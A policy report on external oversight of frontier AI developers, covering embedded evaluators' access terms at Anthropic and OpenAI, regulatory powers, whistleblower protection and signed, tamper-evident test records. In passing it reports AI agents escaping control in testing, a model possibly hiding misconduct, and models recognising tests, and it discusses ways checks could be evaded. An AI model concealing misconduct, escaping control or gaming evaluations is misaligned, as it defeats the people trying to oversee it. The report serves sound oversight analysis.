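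That phrase could mean many things, since someone in a developer's sales team sees far less than someone who runs its safety tests. Six days later an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), set out a more precise standard:

- **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. No frontier developer owns or governs them, does other significant business with them or makes their payment depend on what they find.
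- **Variety.** Each developer embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
- **Openness.** Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak to the developer's board without going through its managers. The developer can redact only to protect a few critical interests, such as security and intellectual property, and only within a time limit.
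- **Protection from retaliation.** An unflattering report doesn't expose evaluators to a lawsuit or cost them their funding.
- **Access.** Evaluators can use the same systems, data and offices as senior employees who do similar work, and can talk to relevant staff one to one. The exceptions cover sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

More than 100 people signed the letter in a personal capacity, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some work for evaluation organisations that would gain from the access the signatories demand. But the letter's conditions on independence would exclude some firms that might want the work.

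The first of these conditions came into question almost immediately. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic would pay for the work, although it acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture and Anthropic had also announced a large partnership in December 2025, under which Accenture planned to train about 30,000 staff to use Claude. That partnership seems hard to reconcile with the Forum's rule against other significant business.

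OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessors the same month. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, notes that the principles give the developer time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that others could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that the developer broke its own rules, since nobody can exploit that finding and the public may want to know quickly.

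### The dispute over publication

In mid-October Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Its two unnamed sources said the companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October, more than three weeks after the pledges. One said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October. The companies were also discussing whether their employees should watch evaluators at work, and whether to stop people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

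Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

Both companies feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to their rivals. The concern is reasonable because the same few organisations work with several developers and have security problems of their own. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its public-facing systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. But the information a developer most wants to protect, such as how it trained a model, can also explain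 why the model is dangerous. The negotiations were largely about who would decide what to protect in each case.

### The Anthropic and OpenAI terms

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR employees desks, company hardware and access to internal systems. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators, it said, could see this material and give the public their reasoned conclusions.

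METR's arrangement is the most open of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing. At the most restricted level, evaluators conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, has this access while it reviews one chapter of an Anthropic risk report. At the middle level, evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge.

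OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them, Apollo Research and the non-profit research laboratory Transluce, have described their terms in detail. The table compares those terms with METR's at Anthropic, as Reuters and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* report them.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
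|---|---|---|---|
| People and duration | Six people, no end date reported | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December, number of people not given |
| Open to evaluators | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see | Selected models at various stages of training, with related code, data and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with their unedited reasoning, plus selected tests and records |
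| Closed | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anything outside the agreed claims, models and dates, and anything OpenAI withholds on technical, security or intellectual property grounds | Anything else, unless OpenAI grants a request |
| Who picks staff to interview | Anthropic encourages staff to treat METR's team as colleagues | OpenAI, though Apollo can suggest names | OpenAI |
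| Redaction | Anthropic can require it in narrow categories fixed in advance | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Veto | None over findings on risks, incidents or practices | None over conclusions, but Apollo can't publish what it learned only from staff unless OpenAI confirms it | None over the report as a whole, but Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
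| Right to object publicly | Yes, without revealing what Anthropic removed | Yes, including when OpenAI refuses to confirm something | Yes, including a list of the access requests OpenAI declined |
| Payment | None | Not reported | None, but OpenAI covers computing and equipment |

The other two agreements at OpenAI are narrower or less clearly independent. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for success. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, which the newsletter thezvi quotes, that the arrangement was "less expansive" than METR had proposed. METR had wanted to analyse OpenAI's internal incidents and examine whether training might be hiding evidence of worse misalignment. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on the two organisations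 agreeing on its scope.

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. The work may well make the models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to an independent check. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined.

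### How far the terms meet the conditions and pledges

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes close to meeting the Forum's condition on access. But the closed categories go beyond the exceptions the Forum would allow, since they include model architecture and legal advice, which belong to Anthropic rather than to its customers. Anthropic told evaluators that it worried about leaks of its architecture because evaluators might also work for other companies, and that it would generally try to share architectural details when they really mattered. They could matter, for example, if a new design made a model's reasoning harder to read.

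OpenAI's agreements do not give assessors the same access as employees. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. She also said that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees. Her comments appear in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR story.

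The restriction on conversations may do the most damage. If an employee OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Someone with bad news about a manager's project is unlikely to raise it on those terms, particularly after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over how they had shared information in an outside collaboration. Von Arx said employees "help you find your blind spots", which this rule makes much less likely.

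OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to meet other employees and can request formal statements from the company about things they hear informally. It has also told Transluce that it intends to arrange a longer assessment in early 2027, with broader access and information on how test results affect model release decisions. These are fair reasons for starting small, but they don't explain why Altman promised employee-like access in September, when the standards were no more settled.

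OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, which requires an external auditor or evaluator but not employee-like access. The agreements may satisfy the Accord while falling well short of Altman's pledge, so an official who asked only whether OpenAI was keeping its promises could be misled by a yes. According to thezvi, none of the four assessments covers whether the company follows its own safety practices, which is much of what an auditor under the Accord would be expected to examine.

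The main difference in openness is what each company can redact. Anthropic can redact only narrow categories fixed in advance. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove any "non-public information", which covers almost everything an evaluator goes inside a company to see. Transluce must also leave out its results on internal-only models, although access to these is one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators. OpenAI does better in giving Transluce a direct route to the Safety and Security Committee of its foundation's board. The committee will receive the full report, which a regulator could ask to read.

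Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms than METR. SecureBio needs approval to publish, although Amodei promised publication without editorial control. Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights after the current review. OpenAI embeds four organisations at once, more than Anthropic, but all four work on alignment and safeguards, whereas SecureBio covers biological and chemical weapons at Anthropic.

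Neither company's published terms give evaluators much protection if they publish harsh findings. METR is in the best position to do so because it accepts no payment for these assessments and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It could withstand losing a developer's goodwill, although it would then lose its access too. METR also uses free credit from the companies it assesses, so it isn't fully independent of them.

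The apparent gap between the two companies may partly reflect who described the terms. Anthropic supplied most of the details of its agreement with METR, while Apollo and Transluce described the limits on their work at OpenAI. METR has said its report on Anthropic will describe its scope, access and limitations. Until that report appears, Anthropic's more favourable assessment depends heavily on the company's own account.

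The first complaint from inside one of these arrangements concerns Apollo Research's pilot with OpenAI. Apollo's announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), listed four subjects, including how models behave when OpenAI uses them internally. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo may be unable to reach a conclusion on most of the four subjects. Readers know about the problem only because Apollo had secured the right to describe the pilot's limits, which it considered an essential part of the agreement.

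### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. A large bank understands its own risks better than any outsider, so examiners work on its premises to catch dangerous behaviour early. The problem is similar in AI, since developers also know more about their own risks than outsiders do and need to keep some of that knowledge confidential, but Anthropic admits that embedded evaluators differ from bank examiners in important ways.

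American bank examiners have legal powers that METR and Apollo lack. They can inspect all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and anyone who corruptly obstructs them can go to prison for up to five years. Their agencies can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it or remove its executives. A bank can also show its regulator legally privileged documents without losing the right to withhold them from others. Anthropic has no such protection when it shares privileged documents with METR, so it has more reason than a bank to withhold them.

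Banks pay fees that help fund their supervision, but they don't choose their examiners or decide when an examination ends. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them, and OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends. But METR and Apollo can publish their findings, while bank examiners' reports are confidential. Publicity is almost the only pressure embedded evaluators can apply, so redaction matters more for them than it would for a bank examiner.

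Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the comparison with bank examiners is unfavorable to Anthropic, because large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and rotate their staff. Six people, he says, will spend most of their capacity keeping up with the documents. Large teams can miss things too. In 2012 the New York Times reported that about 110 examiners from two agencies worked inside JPMorgan Chase. None of them sat in the investment office whose trades lost the bank more than $6 billion that year.

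Examiners can also grow too close to a bank. In 2009 William Dudley, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had not done more to prevent the financial crisis. Beim found that staff deferred too much to the banks and feared contradicting their superiors, and that layers of internal review weakened their findings. One supervisor told him of seeing capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

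Beim relied on interviews and did not compare examiners who worked inside banks with those who worked outside, so he could not show that daily contact caused the deference. Some of the trouble came from the examiners' own managers. His findings are still a warning for AI, where evaluators share offices with people they may like, admire and want to work for.

Rotating evaluators is the usual remedy, and one well-designed study suggests that changing the organisation they work for matters. In 2014 Sumit Agarwal and three colleagues studied American banks that federal and state examiners took turns inspecting on a schedule fixed by law. Federal examiners lowered banks' safety ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did, although both applied the same rules to the same banks. The researchers attributed the difference mainly to state examiners' concern for the local economy, and found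 no evidence that examiners' hopes of getting banking jobs explained it.

The study shows that a bank's rating can depend on who inspects it, and that a second organisation may notice or report what the first did not, but it doesn't show that familiarity made the state examiners lenient. At an AI developer, alternating METR with another group would test for differences between organisations better than replacing one METR employee with another. Alternating would also mean losing knowledge of the developer. After JPMorgan's losses, the Federal Reserve's inspector general found that the New York Fed's team had lost much of its knowledge of the investment office in a 2011 reorganisation.

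METR's security rules require its team at Anthropic to work separately even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, and those colleagues cannot see the team's work. This reduces the risk of leaks, but it also makes it harder for METR to add another safeguard, a review of the evidence by someone who has never shared an office with Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could allow one or two such reviewers to read the full file on its premises.

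Despite these problems, resident supervision seems to do some good. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser reported in 2020 that banks that received more attention from Federal Reserve supervisors held less risky loans than similar banks that received less, without growing more slowly or earning lower profits. But those supervisors had enforcement powers, so the result may not apply to evaluators who stay at a company's invitation.

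### Access is not evidence

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a distinction that officials could easily overlook when a developer announces that outsiders are working in its offices. Access gives evaluators an opportunity to find a problem, but finding nothing is reassuring only if the search was likely to detect a problem that existed. The same applies to OpenAI's search for signs that its agent had read patients' records.

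Suppose a developer has carried out five large training runs, and a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that one of them taught a model to hide its misconduct. An evaluator examines one run, picked at random, and would certainly spot the problem if it were there. If the evaluator finds nothing, the regulator's estimate should fall only to about 44%, because the problem, if it exists, had an 80% chance of being in one of the other four runs. Now suppose instead that the evaluator has full access to all five runs, but has so much to read that it would notice the problem only 20% of the time. A clean report should again lower the estimate to about 44%, so the much better access doesn't make the report stronger evidence.

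METR's choice of OpenAI's largest run is better than a random choice if problems are more likely there. But six people working full time for four months, each reading one record every ten minutes, could read only about 24,000 records, and OpenAI's agents have produced billions. Evaluators will need to search the records by computer, then read a sample of those the search didn't flag to estimate how much it missed.

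A regulator reading an embedded evaluator's report could therefore look first at the record of access. Transluce's promise to list its requests and OpenAI's replies is especially useful because, if OpenAI refuses a request for the results of a particular test, the regulator will know that the test exists, who has the results and what to ask for next.

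## Government powers, inside informants and tamper-evident records

Embedded evaluators depend on a developer's invitation, and most auditors depend on its fees. Regulators can also get evidence that developers control less. They can use legal powers to demand it, hear it from people inside the company, or require computer records that are hard to falsify.

### What the European Commission can demand

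Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to investigate developers of general-purpose models and enforce the AI Act against them. It starts by asking for documents and information. Under *Article 92* of the Act, it can test a model itself if the answers are insufficient. It can also test one of the most capable models to investigate a serious risk to the EU, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists.

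The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows more access for these tests than METR or Apollo Research obtained by agreement. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, its source code and the servers it runs on, along with every level of access the developer gives its own employees. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would track the testers, which would stop the developer from collecting the test questions and preparing its next model for them.

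The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider whether they have had a contract with that developer, or any other, in at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract doesn't automatically exclude an expert, but it could make appointments awkward, because the organisations that know frontier models best have mostly learned about them through agreements with developers.

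A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover under the AI Act. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, hundreds of times the maximum for a violation in California. In urgent cases the Commission can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if it sees a risk of serious harm and has initial evidence that the developer has broken the law.

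These powers have gaps. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office can inspect premises and interview people when it investigates certain AI systems, such as those built by the developer of the underlying model. For the underlying models, the law relies on access to them rather than inspections of premises. European inspectors also have no right of entry in the US, where most leading developers have their main offices. The rules apply to models that developers put on the EU market, so an experimental model that never leaves the company may fall outside them.

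### What the Commission has used so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Two days later, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that the requests had gone to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. The questions covered security, outside testing, monitoring after release, training data and copyright.

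In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 6 November the Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic with more questions about how many incidents their models had caused, which models were responsible and which incidents had happened in Europe.

In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A developer can't report what it hasn't discovered, even if the law requires it to report incidents.

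By early December the Commission did not appear to have announced a compulsory test or a fine for any developer of general-purpose models. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, but the AI Office also has few staff. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official who said the office had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. It may also hesitate for political reasons, since President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced a fine for Google under a different law.

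An unused power can still influence companies that expect the Commission to use it. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years.

### Testing by agreement

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, recently renamed CAISSI) rely largely on agreements with developers for access to unreleased models. Seth and Sankarapu describe this access as voluntary. OpenAI says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that its testing partnerships with the two bodies led to concrete improvements in its systems.

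Agreements have advantages. A developer that expects help with its safeguards may offer a model weeks before release and let its engineers explain how it works, whereas one facing a fine may send everything through its lawyers. But under an agreement, the developer can refuse, delay or offer a narrower test. An institute that publishes a harsh report may worry about its next invitation, as METR did. The Commission does not need an invitation, and a developer that refused it would break the law.

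Legal power doesn't guarantee a useful answer, however. In September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence, about the Hugging Face attack. He sued the company on 16 November. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes his complaint that OpenAI responded with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. His office also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents.

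OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that the suit singled it out over something every major AI laboratory had identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has tested either side's claims. If Bonta is right, a company can answer a demand without revealing much, and officials need a judge or some other source to tell them what is missing.

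### What random inspections achieve

Inspectors usually go where accidents have happened, so comparing inspected workplaces with others raises the same problem as comparing the FDA's announced and unannounced visits. Inspecting workplaces chosen at random avoids this problem.

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator chose some of its inspections in dangerous industries at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. The inspected workplaces later had 9.4% fewer injuries than the comparison group, and the cost of injuries was 26% lower. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, or put companies out of business.

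The study counted injuries from insurance claims rather than from the companies' own safety logs. Inspectors may make a company record its injuries properly, so its logs could show more injuries even as the workplace became safer. AI regulators would face the same difficulty if they judged inspections by how many incidents developers reported afterwards.

In *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, Kjetil Telle (2013) studied how far regulators can trust companies' reports about themselves. Norway's environmental regulator had randomly assigned firms to different kinds of supervision, including self-audits and visits by inspectors. Firms reported fewer violations in their self-audits than the inspectors' visits suggested they should have. Because assignment was random, it is unlikely that inspectors had visited worse firms. Some firms may have hidden violations, while others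 may not have known the rules well enough to notice them. Firms also complied better after an inspector visited.

A regulator can use this method to correct self-reports as well as to catch liars. Suppose 100 firms report an average of one violation each, and inspectors visit 20 of them at random and find an average of three. The regulator can then estimate that the 100 firms have about 300 violations, rather than the 100 they reported.

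Regulators can't copy these experiments directly because there are too few frontier developers, but they could choose at random what to inspect within each company. Suppose a developer runs 200 internal safety tests a year and misreports 20 of them. If the regulator picks ten tests at random and checks their complete records, it has about a 66% chance of finding at least one that was misreported. The developer would have to preserve the records of all 200, because it wouldn't know which ten the regulator would choose.

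The Californian result is harder to apply to AI. An inspector can see that a saw has no guard, and the employer usually knows how to fit one, but if an inspector finds that a model deceives its users, there may be no known fix. Telle's result is more relevant because it concerns the difference between what a company reports and what an outsider finds.

### Who uncovers wrongdoing

A random check only works if the regulator has a complete list to choose from, and employees may be the only people who know that something is missing from it. The best-known evidence on how valuable such employees are comes from corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Excluding cases that a company's own management revealed, employees exposed 17%, more than any other group. Auditors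 exposed 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main financial regulator, exposed 7%.

In 82% of the cases where the name of the employee who exposed the fraud became public, the person said they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to expose fraud. In healthcare, where people who expose fraud against the government can receive a share of what it recovers, employees exposed 41% of cases, compared with 14% in other industries.

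The study includes only frauds that somebody uncovered, so it can't show how many employees stayed silent. AI safety problems may also be harder to report than fraud. An accountant who finds a false invoice has a document a prosecutor will understand, but an engineer who thinks a model is becoming harder to monitor may have only a technical judgement that colleagues dispute.

### What whistleblower law covers

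SB 53, California's frontier AI law, protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for reporting concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

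SB 53 does not protect contractors or most of a developer's employees. A software engineer who comes across a hidden test result might have to rely on an older Californian law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government. SB 53 doesn't protect employees who go to a journalist or an outside evaluator, and it offers no reward. It also sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, so an employee worried about a smaller danger would need to show a suspected breach of some law to be protected.

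EU law protects more people. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive now covers breaches of the AI Act, and applies to contractors, shareholders and former staff as well as employees. It can also protect someone who goes public, for example if the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report. However, it does not cover dangers that break no law, and it may not protect the job of an engineer in San Francisco whose contract falls under Californian law.

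The AI Office has had its own reporting tool for insiders since November 2025. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, says insiders can report in any official EU language. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the tool is the only one of the office's three reporting routes that allows anonymity. Anonymity protects insiders less when only four or five people knew the information, because the company may be able to work out who reported it.

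### The dismissed OpenAI researchers

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account. OpenAI's security team had asked the three to unlock their personal phones because it suspected them of leaking information about the design of its models to an outside researcher. Balesni said investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, whom METR had engaged to help with its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, as the suspected leaker. In September, a news site had published a story about a new technique in GPT-6 Astra. Greenblatt denies giving reporters any confidential information.

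OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company referred to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. OpenAI told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, a private messaging app with disappearing messages, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

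The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and say they never received a written explanation. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says he had permission to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from it. Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI says the access itself was not the problem.

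The three safety researchers OpenAI fired had all campaigned to keep models' written reasoning readable so that people could monitor it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. A company may have good legal reasons for not publishing evidence against former staff, but a company with a weak case would also stay silent. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter, including one to keep working with outside auditors. But as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, it would have said so whether or not it meant it.

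SB 53 would not easily settle the matter. Telling METR something does not count as a report to anyone on the law's list, but warning a manager about a catastrophic risk can. A court would therefore have to decide why OpenAI dismissed them, which the two sides dispute. The court could at least order OpenAI to produce its evidence.

Whoever is right, the dismissals may discourage others. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders. He is not a neutral witness, but even a modest increase in fear could matter. Suppose five people know about a serious breach and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it. The regulator then has a 41% chance of hearing about it. If fear reduces each person's chance to 2%, the regulator's chance falls to 10%.

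The letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Written rules on what staff may tell evaluators, and through which channels, would also protect the company by making a real leak easier to prove. A regulator could require such rules from every developer that hosts evaluators.

### How a chip can sign a test result

Some evidence needn't depend on anyone's courage or honesty. Christoph Schnabl, Daniel Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running safety tests inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. The method works roughly as follows:

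1. The developer and the regulator agree on a program that will load the model, ask the test questions and calculate a score. Both can read the program.
2. They start the program in the enclave. The chip calculates the program's fingerprint, a short string of characters that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single letter of the program.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key that its manufacturer built into it. Both sides check the signature, so they know that the agreed program is running on a genuine chip before they send it anything.
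4. The developer sends the model's weights and the regulator sends the questions, encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
5. The program takes fingerprints of the weights and the questions, then runs the test.
6. The enclave releases only the score and the fingerprints, with a signature that anyone can check later.

The signature proves that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, without the regulator seeing the weights. The developer never sees the questions, so it can't train its next model on them.

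A signed test score doesn't prove that the test was any good. If the questions were easy, the score is weak evidence of safety, and a model that recognises tests can recognise one inside an enclave. Nor does the signature prove that the public is using the model that was tested. To show that, the developer would also have to run the released model in enclaves that confirm its fingerprint to users, or let inspectors take fingerprints of the weights on its servers. The filters and instructions around the model would need fingerprints too.

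A developer could also run the test ten times on slightly different models and publish only the best result. To prevent this, the regulator could require a tamper-evident log of every run. Each entry in such a log includes a fingerprint of the previous entry, so changing an old entry creates a mismatch with the next one. If the developer sends the latest fingerprint to the regulator every day, it can't rewrite earlier entries undetected. It could still leave a run out, unless the only computers able to run the model write to the log automatically.

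### Maturity and cost

Tamper-evident logs are a mature technology. Since 2018, Google's Chrome has required new website security certificates to appear in such public logs. Signed tests of AI models are much less developed. Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that ran standard tests on a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. It showed that the method can work, but it used ordinary processors, which are far slower than the specialised chips developers use. Frontier models are also much larger and need many chips working together.

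Newer AI chips have secure modes. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested the secure mode on Nvidia's H100 chip and found that it slowed most typical language-model requests by less than 7%. So the computing need not be very expensive, and most of the cost would probably come from adapting the developer's software and paying experts to check the agreed program.

Security is a greater worry. In October 2025 American academics published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from secure enclaves on Intel and AMD processors. Anyone with such a key could forge a signature. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a developer has if the test runs on its own servers. A regulator should therefore have the test run in a data centre that neither side controls.

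Purely mathematical proofs would not require trusting a chip, but they are still slow. Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could prove a single calculation by a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. A long answer requires many such calculations, and 1,000 of them at 15 minutes each would take more than ten days.

### Choosing between them

| | Cost | Speed | Secrecy | Ease of evasion |
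|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | High, because the regulator needs lawyers, expert testers and secure systems | Weeks for answers, probably months for a contested test | Officials may see almost everything, so a leak could do great damage | Moderate. The developer can give thin answers or go to court, but risks a fine |
| Inside informants | Low for the regulator, often very high for the informant | Immediate if someone speaks up, but nobody may | Reports can expose trade secrets and the person who made them | Fairly easy if the developer tells few people or frightens those who know |
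| Signed tests and logs | High to set up, much lower to repeat | Probably hours or days once the system exists | Weights and questions stay hidden | Hard to forge without physical access, but easy to sidestep by deploying a different model |

Legal powers should come first, since a regulator can use them to protect informants and to require signed records, while neither informants nor records can compel a developer to do anything. But a developer would find it hardest to evade all three at once. If an engineer tells the AI Office that a training run went wrong, and gives it a date and a name to ask for, the Office can demand the records of that run. It can then compare them with the fingerprint the developer sent it the week of the run to see whether anyone has changed them since.
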